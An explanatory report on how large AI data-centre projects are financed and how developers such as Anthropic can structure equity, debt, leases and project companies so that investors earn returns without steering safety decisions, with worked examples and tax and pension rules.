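# Limiting investor control when financing large AI computing projects

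## How outside money pays for AI computing and gives its owners influence

Developers train and run large AI models in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips with the power and cooling to run them. Their size is usually measured by how much electricity the machines can draw. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI put the largest site in November at about 1,037 megawatts, which is more than the city of San Diego draws on average.

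A site of that size costs tens of billions of dollars. The companies that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), do not earn enough to pay for what they are building. The rest of the money comes from sovereign wealth funds, pension funds, infrastructure funds, banks, chip makers and cloud companies. All of them want a return, and many also want some say over the business. That influence can extend to safety decisions, such as whether to hold back a model or how much to spend on protecting it from theft. Limiting investor control means arranging the finance so that investors get their return but cannot steer those decisions.

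### Equity, debt, leases and computing contracts

Equity is money paid for a share of a company, and the company never has to repay it. The investor gets an economic stake (a share of the company's profits and value) and usually votes on matters put to shareholders. An investor's share of the votes can differ from their economic stake. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share. In February 2026 Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the investment firm Coatue led a $30bn purchase of Anthropic shares (GIC, 2026). The deal valued the company at $380bn including the new money, so the buyers together got just under 8% of it. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81.3bn, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A further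 $26bn came from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make AI chips or rent them out.

A borrower must repay debt with interest by a fixed date, however the business is doing. A lender normally has no vote, but the borrower makes promises in the loan agreement, called covenants, to do or not do certain things. If the borrower breaks one, the lender gains rights, such as demanding early repayment. A convertible note lies between debt and equity because it is a loan that the holder can exchange for shares on agreed terms. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised billions of dollars through convertible notes from backers such as Amazon and Google.

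Under a lease, someone else buys the building or the chips and the developer pays rent. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, relaying *Fortune*, describes a $63bn deal in which Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to meet its obligations, Broadcom covers the gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the amount outstanding. If, for illustration, $40bn were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20bn, Broadcom would pay $9bn to bring the total to $29bn, and the financiers would be left $11bn short.

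Computing contracts resemble leases, except that the developer reserves capacity in machines that a cloud company owns and runs. Some require part of the price in advance. Others are take-or-pay commitments, under which the buyer pays for the agreed capacity even if it goes unused. Anthropic has promised Google at least $111.1bn up to July 2033 and Amazon $110bn up to April 2036, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which quotes the draft prospectus: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

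A lease or computing contract is a form of finance even though the developer receives no cash, because another party spends the money first and the developer pays it back over years. The other party can also borrow against this promise to pay. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes a common arrangement in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*. A separate company acquires or builds the data centre with equity from a group of sponsors and debt from private lenders. A large technology company signs a long lease or reserves the capacity, and its payments service the debt.

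### Why developers cannot pay from their own income

On 30 September 2026 Anthropic held $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments. Against this it had committed to about $895.4bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, by The Tech Portal's account of the amended share-sale filing. The payments stretch to 2045 and only $69.8bn falls due within twelve months, so the company is in no danger of running dry soon. Its cash still covers only about 15% of the total. Adding the whole $107.3bn from the November share sales would bring that to about 27%, before counting anything spent in the meantime. (Lower totals are in circulation: a September draft gave $518bn for six partners, and a *New York Times* tally in October came to $807bn.)

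Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving Claude to customers. The financial strain comes instead from training, research and internal use, which took at least $5.9bn of a computing bill of about $8.9bn, and from ordering capacity 12 to 18 months before the revenue it supports. Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost about $103bn a year on average once delivered. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96bn, up 47% from the quarter before, or about $68bn annualized. Continued growth at that pace would close the gap, but Anthropic would still owe the payments if revenue stalled.

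The largest technology companies are far richer, but they are also borrowing. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* puts their expected capital spending for 2026 at about $220bn for Amazon, $200bn for Alphabet, $175bn for Microsoft and $150bn for Meta. The total is $745bn, compared with the $725bn that Fortune (2026) reported in July. Together with Oracle, these companies sold $218bn of bonds in the first nine months of the year. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* cites an Epoch AI analysis which found that the five companies' infrastructure spending was growing at about 70% a year and their cash from operations at about 23%. At those rates, spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

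Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) takes Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. If that is right, a developer with several willing funders has some room to turn down bad terms, though less when dealing with the few companies that can supply the chips.

### The decisions to protect

A safety-relevant decision is a choice that affects how dangerous an AI system may be. These are the decisions worth protecting from investor control. Most of a developer's decisions, such as those about prices, offices or ordinary hiring, are not safety-relevant, and investors can reasonably expect a say in some of them.

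| Decision | Why an investor might want it to go the other way |
|---|---|
| Pausing or slowing training | The next model earns later, while rent and interest fall due on time. |
| Delaying a release | A rival may win the customers first. |
| Restricting a release to fewer users or fewer abilities | The developer has already paid for the model and now sells less of it. |
| Withdrawing a model already on sale | Revenue drops at once, and customers may claim damages. |
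| Spending on security | The cost is certain, and the benefit is a theft that never happens. |
| Admitting outside evaluators | They take time, see trade secrets and may publish findings that lower the share price. |
| Giving computing capacity to safety research | The same chips could serve paying customers. |

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in Berlin that a one-gigawatt site brings in about $40bn a year, so a three-month delay pushes back roughly $10bn, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. The figure is best read as a seller's estimate, because Nvidia sells equipment meant to open sites sooner.

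Developers paused some training in 2026, and such a pause need not leave the machines idle. Anthropic says that customer demand exceeds the computing it has. If so, chips freed from training could earn money immediately by serving customers. A lender who wants the rent paid over the next five years may therefore hardly mind a pause, while a shareholder who bought in because of the next model will mind much more.

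Investors do not always push for haste. Muppidi and Hirsch note that Anthropic gave 94 of the 335 pages of its filing to risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the liabilities that could follow. An investor who expects to hold the shares for decades has reason to fear a disaster. But much of the harm would fall on people who own no shares, so even a patient investor has less interest in caution than the public does.

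### Five channels of influence

Investors can press on these decisions through votes, board seats, contractual vetoes, control over the next payment and control over computing supply.

Shareholders' votes give them mostly indirect influence. They elect directors and approve large transactions such as mergers, but they do not ordinarily vote on whether to release a model. But a majority that dislikes a pause can replace the directors who allowed it.

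Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the budget and see confidential information. A director chosen by an investor can argue against a delay before anyone outside the company knows it is being discussed.

Contractual vetoes include consent rights, which let an investor block certain decisions listed in a contract, and the covenants in loan agreements. These vetoes can affect safety even if the contract doesn't mention it. For example, a right to approve any large change to the budget would also apply to an emergency security programme.

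Investors control the next payment when they provide money in stages or on conditions. Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom, as UA.News describes it, lets Anthropic issue up to $42bn of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover eligible lease payments. The interest rate is 9%, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, it rises to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42bn, the higher rate would add about $1.7bn a year in interest, and the discount would give the holder roughly 18% more shares than conversion at the market price. The reported conditions concern revenue, not safety, but a developer that missed them because it held back a model would face the same penalty as one that missed them because of poor sales. Google and AMD also tie part of their funding to leases or to the start-up of their own equipment.

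Whoever owns the machines controls the supply of computing. Anthropic warned investors that its business could be harmed if suppliers curtailed, repriced or ended its access to computing, CNA reported. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, the filing also said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needs. This shows that suppliers can withhold computing, though it is evidence of commercial rivalry, not of pressure over safety.

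Long contracts both weaken and strengthen this channel of influence. Anthropic's Broadcom leases bind both parties except in case of default, so Anthropic cannot be cut off arbitrarily, but it must keep paying through any pause. Its contract with SpaceX makes a pause cheaper because Anthropic can end it on 90 days' notice from 2027.

One company may have several of these sources of influence. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, critical suppliers and direct rivals, and that 47% of its 2025 sales went through them. Anthropic wrote that its reliance on so few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest". Taking away Amazon's votes would not end Anthropic's reliance on Amazon's data centres.

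Limiting investors' votes therefore restricts only the first two channels of influence, votes and board seats. It restricts board seats only partly, because an investor can obtain a seat by contract without owning any voting shares. Limiting influence through vetoes, staged payments and computing supply requires separate terms.

### An invented one-gigawatt project

A hypothetical project makes it easier to compare the different ways of structuring finance. An AI developer wants a one-gigawatt campus that costs $40bn, including chips. Outside investors provide $12bn of equity and $28bn of debt.

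The price is realistic. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) reports a Bloomberg estimate of about $30bn to build and equip a one-gigawatt site near Abilene in Texas, including $17.1bn for chips and servers. Huang's figure is $50bn, including land and power. BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* cites an Epoch AI estimate of $35.8bn for Colossus 2, Elon Musk's data centre, whose machines can draw about 946 megawatts. That is roughly $38bn per gigawatt, between the other two figures, if the cost and the power figure cover the same stage of building.

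The estimates differ partly because people count different things towards a gigawatt. Epoch AI has also put the typical cost at $44bn per gigawatt of server power, which excludes electricity for cooling and other overheads. In a separate cost model, Epoch AI assumes that a whole site uses 1.14 times as much energy as its computing equipment. At that ratio, $44bn per gigawatt of server power is about $39bn per gigawatt for the whole site.

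In the hypothetical project, the equity holders lose first. A 10% cost overrun would add $4bn, equal to a third of the equity. If the finished campus were worth only $28bn, the equity would be worthless, but the lenders could still, on paper, be repaid in full. Both groups are worse off as time passes because chips age quickly. In Epoch AI's model, owning and running a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5bn a year, or about $13bn if the computing equipment lasts only three years.

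Someone has to pay that cost every year, and the contract with the developer determines who loses money when training pauses. If the developer pays only for what it uses, a pause that leaves machines idle reduces the income of the campus's investors, which gives them a strong reason to want a way to prevent one. Under a take-or-pay commitment, the developer owes rent whether or not it uses the machines, so the investors have little reason to care what it does with them as long as it can keep paying.

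## What sovereign, pension and infrastructure funds offer and ask for

Sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and infrastructure funds can all pay for a large part of a one-gigawatt campus, but they owe their money to different people. A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's savings and usually has no deadline for returning them. A pension fund invests workers' contributions and must pay pensions every month for decades. An infrastructure fund is raised by a management firm from other investors and buys assets such as power stations, ports and data centres. The firm normally has to return the money after ten to twelve years, so it must sell what it bought.

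The table shows the usual pattern, though individual funds depart from it.

| | Sovereign wealth fund | Pension fund | Infrastructure fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Decades, often with no end date | Decades, with pensions to pay throughout | Ten to twelve years, with a sale before the end |
| Return sought | Varies with the state's aims | Moderate and steady | Higher, to cover fees and building risk |
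| Construction risk | Accepts some | Prefers a finished, let site | Takes it on as its business |
| Risk that chips age quickly | Accepts some, especially if it also buys technology shares | Poor fit | Accepts it if a tenant's rent repays the chips |
| Control it asks for | Information and consultation, with some minority vetoes | Votes and minority vetoes, sometimes a board seat | Control or joint control of the asset |

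Sovereign, pension and infrastructure funds can all be very large. Canadian pension funds hold over C$3 trillion, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *Federal Government Proposes Changes to 30 Percent Rule to Spur Pension Investment*. But no fund puts all its money into one site. The Abu Dhabi investor MGX raised $49bn for its AI fund in 2026, and the $12bn of equity in the hypothetical project would take about a quarter of that. A developer will therefore probably have several funds in one deal, each with its own terms.

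A fund with a higher return target has more to lose from a delay. US public pension plans commonly assume that their whole portfolio will earn about 7% a year, and infrastructure funds that build new sites aim higher. Suppose, with invented figures, that one fund wants 8% a year on the project's $12bn of equity and another wants 15%, and that both plan to sell after seven years and take no income before then. The first needs a sale price of about $21bn and the second about $32bn. If a pause puts buyers off and the sale comes a year late at the same price, the first fund's return drops from 8% to 7% a year and the second's from 15% to 13%.

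Construction risk ends when the site opens, but the chips keep losing value. In Bloomberg's estimate for the site near Abilene, chips and servers made up 57% of the cost. At that share, the invented project would spend about $23bn on chips and servers and $17bn on everything else, including land, buildings, power and cooling. The chips and servers would lose about $4.6bn of value a year if they last five years, or $7.6bn a year if they last three. Pension and infrastructure funds are used to toll roads and pipelines, which last for decades, so they will usually want a tenant to commit to enough rent to cover the cost of the chips before they become worthless.

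### The AI Infrastructure Partnership and Aligned

Deals often combine the three kinds of capital. The asset manager BlackRock, its infrastructure arm Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), MGX, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) to pay for data centres and their power supply (Aligned Data Centers, 2025). AIP aims to raise $30bn of equity and reach $100bn with debt, the same split of 30% equity and 70% debt as in the invented project.

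AIP closed its first investment on 21 July 2026, when it joined MGX and GIP in buying all the equity in Aligned, a US company that builds and runs data centres. The deal valued the business at about $40bn including debt, and the buyers committed a further $5bn for expansion. Aligned Data Centers (2026) reports 51 campuses and more than 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, some of it still planned. The invented campus also costs $40bn, for a single gigawatt, but the prices are not comparable because the invented campus's price includes all the chips and a finished site.

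The buyers took full control of Aligned. Its chief executive and management team stay, and the announcement includes a promise of "operational independence", but the buyers hold every share and can replace the board if they change their minds. Aligned is a landlord, not an AI developer, so owning it gives them no vote on whether a tenant pauses training or holds back a model. They could still put pressure on a tenant through rent, renewal terms or the supply of new space.

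The sellers were Macquarie Asset Management's infrastructure funds and their co-investors. Such funds normally buy a business, expand it and then sell it. A developer that leases from an infrastructure fund should therefore expect a change of landlord during a long lease, and should write limits on the landlord's powers that also bind the next owner.

Much of the money in infrastructure funds comes from sovereign and pension funds. BlackRock bought GIP for $12.5bn in 2024 to make the large infrastructure investments that these funds wanted, according to Energy Connects' *BlackRock, MGX Make $40 Billion Bet on AI Boom*. An infrastructure fund's manager makes the decisions, and its investors typically have few rights beyond receiving reports and their share of the profits. This helps a developer that wants many investors and little interference, as long as it can work with the manager.

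MGX is harder to classify. The National's *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* (2026) describes it as a private investment firm whose partners are Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. MGX's chairman is Abu Dhabi's deputy ruler and national security adviser, but the firm also invests money from outside Abu Dhabi. It invested in OpenAI in 2025 and took part in two Anthropic funding rounds, including the $65bn one in May 2026. It therefore has stakes in two rival AI developers and in Aligned, which could lease data centres to either.

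Other funds prefer joint ventures in which no partner holds a majority. In October 2024 the data-centre company Equinix announced a US venture meant to raise more than $15bn. CPP Investments, which manages Canada's national pension fund, and Singapore's GIC would each hold 37.5%, and Equinix 25%. The two funds supply most of the equity, but Equinix runs the sites. GIC also buys shares directly in AI developers such as Anthropic.

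### Why US tax law rewards foreign states for staying out of control

Section 892 of the US tax code exempts foreign governments from US tax on income from American shares, bonds and certain other investments. The standard US tax on dividends paid to foreigners is 30%, unless a treaty lowers it, so the exemption can save up to $30m on a $100m dividend. The exemption does not cover income from commercial activity, income from a business the government controls, or gains from selling a stake in such a business.

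The statute treats a government as controlling a business if it holds at least 50% of it, by value or by votes, or has any other interest that gives it "effective control". Under the current rules, which date from 1988, a minority stake can qualify if it is large enough to give control in practice. A smaller stake can also qualify when combined with other ties to the business, for example if the government is also a major lender to it or owns a natural resource it depends on.

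In December 2025 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposed a broader definition of control, which would cover control over a business's operations, management, board decisions or investor decisions. Its *Income of Foreign Governments and of International Organizations* (2025) gives examples, and the main ones are a useful checklist for anyone writing terms for a sovereign fund.

| What the foreign government has | Effective control under the proposal? |
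|---|---|
| 40% of the shares, with two other investors at 30% each and no vetoes | No |
| A right to discuss purchases and sales in a committee, but not to decide them | No |
| One director of three, who alone can appoint or dismiss the manager | Yes |
| One director of three, who alone can veto the budget, dividends, new shares and large capital spending | Yes |
| One director of three, plus an investor that earns significant revenue from the government and always votes with it | Yes |
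| A loan with vetoes over the budget, capital spending, dividends and new borrowing | Yes |

The proposal would also treat a government as controlling any business for which it acts as managing partner, whatever the size of its stake.

These rules are not yet law, so the 50% limit and the 1988 rules still apply. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, reports that investors objected because the proposal might turn ordinary minority vetoes into control. In January 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, promised to "preserve established market practices", and in February a spokesperson said the department was revising the text. At the end of May the government proposed to exempt existing holdings and allow a transition period of at least 90 days, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury, IRS Issue Section 892 Proposed Regulations to Provide Grandfathering Protection*. The old rules would also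 continue to cover a stake that a fund is bound by contract to buy before the transition ends. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) noted in June that officials had not said whether they would issue a new proposal or go straight to a final rule.

McDermott's *IRS releases regulations affecting the taxation of foreign governments* explains that a state-owned fund company loses its tax exemption on everything it holds if it is itself a controlled commercial entity. This could happen if the company joins a partnership that runs a business, because the tax rules may treat the partnership's business as the fund's own. Final rules that took effect in December 2025 protect a partner that has no personal liability for the partnership's debts, cannot sign contracts for it, has no right to take part in its management and does not control it. A partner with no more than 5% of the equity, which is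 $600m in the invented project, only has to meet the conditions on liability and contracts and not hold the managing role. The fund still pays tax on its share of the partnership's commercial income, but staying passive protects the exemption on the rest of its portfolio.

The proposal would also treat lending as a commercial activity unless it meets certain conditions. In one example, a fund engages in commercial activity by negotiating a single loan to a company in which it owns no shares. Buying bonds in a registered public offering, or from other investors on an established market without negotiating the terms, would not count as commercial activity. Mondaq's *IRS releases proposed and final regulations affecting foreign governments* concludes that a sovereign fund that wants to lend should do so through a separate entity. The bond rule is convenient for developers because a fund that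 must stay out of the negotiations cannot write covenants to suit itself.

But the tax test was not designed to protect safety decisions. A sovereign fund could hold 40% of the shares and attend meetings about a planned release as a consultant without losing the exemption. That fund would not be passive in the sense that matters for safety, which requires that an investor have no board seat, no access to sensitive technical information and no part in substantive decisions. The final rule may well be looser than the proposal, given the Treasury's promises, and some funds may decide that a veto is worth the tax. A developer should therefore write its own limits into the contract and treat section 892 as a reason the fund may accept them.

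A state-backed investor that is separate from the state qualifies for the exemption only if a single state wholly owns and controls it. MGX, which has G42 among its partners, would have to show that it meets this condition before relying on the exemption. Without the exemption, MGX has less reason to avoid control.

### Canada's limit on pension funds' votes

Canada restricts its pension funds more directly. Under the 30% rule, a fund may not hold shares that carry more than 30% of the votes for a company's directors, with limited exceptions. The rule is in the federal pension regulations, and most provinces have copied it into their own law. Bennett Jones points out that the rule does not limit a fund's economic stake, so Canadian funds that want more than 30% of a company have taken the excess in non-voting shares.

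Suppose that a Canadian pension fund wants $5bn of the invented project's $12bn of equity, and that each dollar of voting shares carries the same vote. The other investors hold $7bn of voting shares, so the most the fund can hold is $3bn, which is 30% of the $10bn total. Its remaining $2bn must be non-voting. An easy mistake is to calculate the 30% from all $12bn of equity, which would give the fund $3.6bn of voting shares and $1.4bn without votes. Only $10.6bn of the equity would then carry votes, and the fund would have 34% of them.

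In December 2024 the federal government announced that it would remove the 30% rule for investments in Canadian entities, to encourage pension funds to invest at home. It did not announce the same change for foreign investments, according to Torys' *Federal fall economic statement 2024* (2024). The change then stalled. Blakes' *The future of Canadian pension governance* describes the removal as still under consideration, with no settled definition of a Canadian entity. The 30% rule is not among the main regulatory changes of spring 2026 listed in Normandin Beaudry's *Federal pension plans*, or among the topics in Blakes' *2026 Federal Budget* (2026), which summarizes the pension measures in the November budget.

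The rule therefore appears to remain in force. The outcome in Ottawa may not matter much for a campus in the United States, because the announced repeal would not affect foreign holdings.

Canadian pension funds may want more control than the 30% rule allows. HR Insider's *Consideration of Government of Canada's Proposal to Remove 30% Rule* reports that pension administrators would like the rule removed for all investments, and that Canadian plans no longer act as passive investors. Because the rule covers only votes for directors, a fund at the 30% limit can still ask for contractual vetoes over the budget or a sale, and it has more reason to do so if it cannot have more votes.

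### Why pension funds object to losing votes

Pension trustees have to act in their members' interest. In the United States, federal law requires those who run private-sector plans to act solely in the interest of members and their beneficiaries. The Labor Department has held since 1988 that this duty covers the votes attached to a plan's shares. Trustees would therefore find it hard to justify giving up votes without getting something for the plan in return.

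The Council of Institutional Investors, an association whose members include many large US public pension funds, wants every share to have one vote. It asks companies that list with unequal voting rights to end them within seven years. It is concerned about accountability, because shareholders who cannot vote cannot remove directors who waste money, overpay themselves or sell the company cheaply to a friend. These fears are reasonable, and they apply equally to companies with good intentions about AI safety.

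The trustees' duty does not require a vote on everything a pension fund buys. Pension funds hold large amounts of government and corporate bonds without votes because they have legal remedies if the borrower does not pay. The same reasoning can apply to non-voting shares if the price is low enough or if the contract protects investors against the abuses they fear. It applies even more easily to a share in a data centre, where the return depends mainly on a tenant's rent and much less on the judgement of the tenant's directors.

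Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 set a record even though the new shareholders cannot outvote its co-founders. This is some evidence that these objections do not stop investors from buying. But some pension funds may have stayed away, and funds that track a share index will buy whatever the index includes, so the sale does not show that pension funds were content. A smaller developer with fewer eager buyers might have to pay more for the same arrangement.

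### Matching the invented project to its funders

The steps below match each part of the hypothetical $40bn campus to a kind of capital. They assume that a separate company owns the campus and that its investors get no shares in the developer.

1. Split the cost by how long each part will last. The chips and servers cost about $23bn and might last three to five years. The other $17bn pays for things that last much longer.
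2. Find out who pays if the developer pauses. Long-term investors should come in only if the rent continues.
3. Match the repayment date of each loan to the life of what it pays for. Loans against the chips should end before the chips lose their value.
4. Give the job of managing construction to an investor that knows how to build and has no tax reason to avoid control.
5. Work out each investor's votes at every stage of the project, including before all the money has arrived.

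One possible result looks like this:

| Amount | Source | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| $3bn of equity | Infrastructure fund | Votes; manages construction and the site |
| $4bn of equity | Sovereign fund | Votes; consultation but no vetoes |
| $5bn of equity | Canadian pension fund | $3bn with votes and $2bn without |
| $18bn of debt | Banks and private lenders | Repaid from rent within the life of the chips |
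| $10bn of debt | Other pension funds and insurers | Long-term bonds against the buildings and power supply |

The infrastructure fund and the pension fund each have 30% of the votes, which is the pension fund's limit under Canadian rules. The sovereign fund has 40% of the votes and a third of the equity by value. Its position matches the IRS example of a 40% holder without effective control.

Small changes can upset this balance. If the articles required a two-thirds majority to sell the site or approve the budget, the other two would have only 60% between them, so the sovereign fund could veto either decision even though it never asked for that power. The IRS has asked for comments on this kind of blocking power, so the tax result would also be uncertain.

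Timing can cause the same problem. A pension fund that dislikes construction risk may want to pay in only once the site opens. Until then, the sovereign fund would hold $4bn of the first $7bn of equity, or 57%, which is over the 50% line. It is safer for all three funds to pay in together, in fixed proportions, with the infrastructure fund promising to cover the first cost overruns. Any extra shares it receives in return should carry no votes, or its share of the vote will grow.

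The sovereign fund should also not lend to the project. A large loan on top of a 40% stake looks much like the combination that the 1988 rules treat as control, and it would give the fund a second way to pressure the developer.

Some warning signs can show up before anyone signs:

- The fund must return its investors' money in year seven, but the developer's lease lasts fifteen. It will need a sale or new loans around year six, and it will want the developer to avoid anything that might frighten a buyer just then.
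- A tax-exempt sovereign fund asks for a veto over the budget. It is risking a valuable exemption for that veto, so the developer should find out what it wants to do with it.
- A pension fund expects fifteen years of income from chips that may last five. When the income falls short, the fund will want to renegotiate, and the developer may need its consent for something else at the time.
- The investor's return rises with the developer's revenue or with the release of the next model. It then has a direct reason to object to a delay, however long it plans to stay.
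- The investor also owns part of a rival developer or supplies the chips. Even a right to be consulted could then give it information about the developer's plans that it should not have.

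## Putting the money in the developer or in a separate project company

An investor can put money into the AI developer or into a project company, a separate legal entity that owns one asset, such as a data centre, and borrows against that asset's income. Shares in the developer are a claim on the firm that trains and releases models, while shares in a project company are a claim on buildings, power equipment and sometimes chips. This choice largely determines what the investor can influence later, since a landlord such as Aligned has no vote in the companies that rent from it.

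The same sum buys much less control of a developer than of a separate project company. Anthropic's May 2026 funding round valued the company at $965bn (Smalera 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*), so $9.6bn would have bought about 1% of it. In the hypothetical $40bn campus, $9.6bn buys 80% of the equity. A 1% shareholder in a developer can rarely change a decision by voting, but still has a shareholder's reason to want the next model early. The campus's owners have less reason to care about models, but they control a site that the developer may find hard to replace. Moving investors from the developer to the campus therefore changes the kind of influence they have, but does not always reduce it.

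Money invested in the developer is more flexible than money in a project company, which can be spent only on the site. Anthropic had raised $141.1bn by the end of June 2026 and still held most of it, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It can spend that money on anything, including safety research or rent during a pause. Most large developers will want both kinds of funding.

### How a project company works

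In the invented project, outside funds hold $9.6bn (80%) of the $12bn of equity and the developer holds the other $2.4bn (20%). The project company borrows $28bn. The developer rents the finished campus for $6bn a year and pays for electricity and upkeep itself.

The developer's stake changes the balance among the owners. If the three funds in the earlier plan keep their proportions, the infrastructure fund holds $2.4bn, the sovereign fund $3.2bn and the Canadian pension fund $4bn, of which $1.6bn carries no votes. The sovereign fund then has 31% of the votes, and the developer and the other two funds have 23% each. The sovereign fund loses the accidental veto that its 40% would have given it over decisions needing a two-thirds majority, but the developer cannot block such decisions either. To stop a sale of the site to a rival, the developer needs a contractual right. In return, the funds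 will probably ask it not to vote when the project company sets or enforces the terms of the developer's lease.

The project company signs the loans, and its lenders take a claim on the site, the chips and the rent. They have no claim on the developer's models or its other property unless the developer adds a guarantee.

Lenders will look mainly at the lease. Five years of rent comes to $30bn. At an invented interest rate of 7%, repaying the $18bn borrowed against the chips over that period takes about $22bn. Interest at 6% on the other $10bn of debt takes $3bn. That leaves $5bn for the owners, who put in $12bn. The owners get the rest of their money back only if someone keeps renting the campus or buys it, so they will want a longer lease or a promise about the site's value when the lease ends.

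The infrastructure fund manages construction and then the building, including its power and cooling. The developer runs the machines inside.

If the developer stops paying rent, it normally has a short period to catch up. After that, the project company can end the lease and look for another tenant. If the project company then fails to pay its own lenders, they can take it over or sell the site. Suppose the project company still owes $24bn and the site sells for $20bn. The lenders get all $20bn and lose $4bn, the funds lose their $9.6bn, and the developer loses its $2.4bn and the use of the machines. The developer keeps its models but needs somewhere else to run them.

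### Meta's Hyperion venture

Meta used this form for Hyperion, a data centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital (Meta, 2025). The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%, and each side pays that share of about $27bn in development costs. Meta contributed land and half-finished buildings, the funds put in about $7bn of cash, and the venture paid about $3bn to Meta.

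The $27bn covers buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections. Meta did not list chips among the costs, so it presumably buys them separately. If so, the investors in Hyperion don't own the chips, which age fastest, whereas the investors in the invented campus own $23bn of them.

Blue Owl's funds borrowed part of their share by selling bonds privately to PIMCO, a large bond manager, and other investors. The law firm Milbank (2025), which advised on the sale, describes it as an offering by the funds to raise capital for the venture, so the borrower was on Blue Owl's side of the deal, not Meta's. According to press reports quoted on the website invest24, the financing included more than $27bn of debt and about $2.5bn of equity. Meta's announcement does not give the total debt, so these figures are less certain than the ownership split. They also exceed the funds'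 $21.6bn share of the costs, possibly because the bonds cover interest until the rent begins. If the figures are right, debt supplied over 90% of the money, compared with 70% in the invented project.

Lenders would be unlikely to accept so little equity without strong promises from Meta. Its leases run for only four years once construction is complete, with options to extend. To make up for the short leases, Meta gave a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or does not renew it, and certain conditions are met, it pays the venture part of the loss if the campus is then worth less than expected, up to a cap.

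Suppose, with invented figures, that Meta had guaranteed a value of $20bn and capped its payment at $12bn. If it left when the campus was worth $13bn, it would pay $7bn. If the campus was worth only $5bn, it would pay $12bn and the venture would bear the remaining $3bn of the loss. Meta has not announced the real cap, so outsiders cannot tell how much leaving would cost. But the structure lets a developer give up a site after a few years and know in advance the most it would have to pay, which is valuable to a company that may later want to use less computing.

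Meta also manages the construction and the finished property. Blue Owl's funds own most of the campus, but their staff have no obvious reason to be in the buildings day to day.

That much control by the minority owner raises the question of whether the venture belongs on its balance sheet. According to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026), Meta keeps the venture's assets and debts off its own balance sheet because it judges that it is not the "primary beneficiary". Its auditor, Ernst & Young, marked this judgement as a key matter in the audit. US accounting rules require a company to include such an entity on its balance sheet if it has power over the activities most important to the entity's finances and also stands to gain or lose significantly from them. Meta can therefore leave the venture out only if it fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

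A developer that wants to keep the debt off its balance sheet may have to give up some decisions about the site. It can give the funds more say over selling, refinancing or re-letting the property, since this poses little risk to safety. It should keep control over guards and access to the machines, even if that means putting the debt on its own balance sheet.

### Companies that own only chips

Anthropic has used a different kind of project company, which buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. Smalera, writing in early June 2026 before the deal closed, put it at roughly $36bn, with about $31bn of senior notes and $4.5bn of junior notes, which are repaid after the senior notes. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet* puts the purchase at $35bn. The project company bought about one gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google developed with Broadcom.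 The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone supplied most of the money, and Broadcom promised to cover about $30bn if Anthropic stopped paying.

The chips and the buildings have different owners. Bloomberg's *Google helps secure $35 billion funding for Anthropic data centres* reports that the chips are going to five sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. TeraWulf is developing two of the sites, and other companies the rest. Google guarantees lease payments at all five. To keep the chips running, Anthropic therefore has to stay on good terms with their owner, several landlords, and two guarantors that are also its suppliers.

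The $63bn Broadcom deal of October 2026 uses a second company of this kind. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes senior loans, which three banks are arranging, and junior loans, to which only Blackstone has committed so far. Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026) reports that the junior loans total roughly $18bn, which leaves about $45bn of senior loans. Blackstone's funds took $9bn of the junior loans at a yield above 10%.

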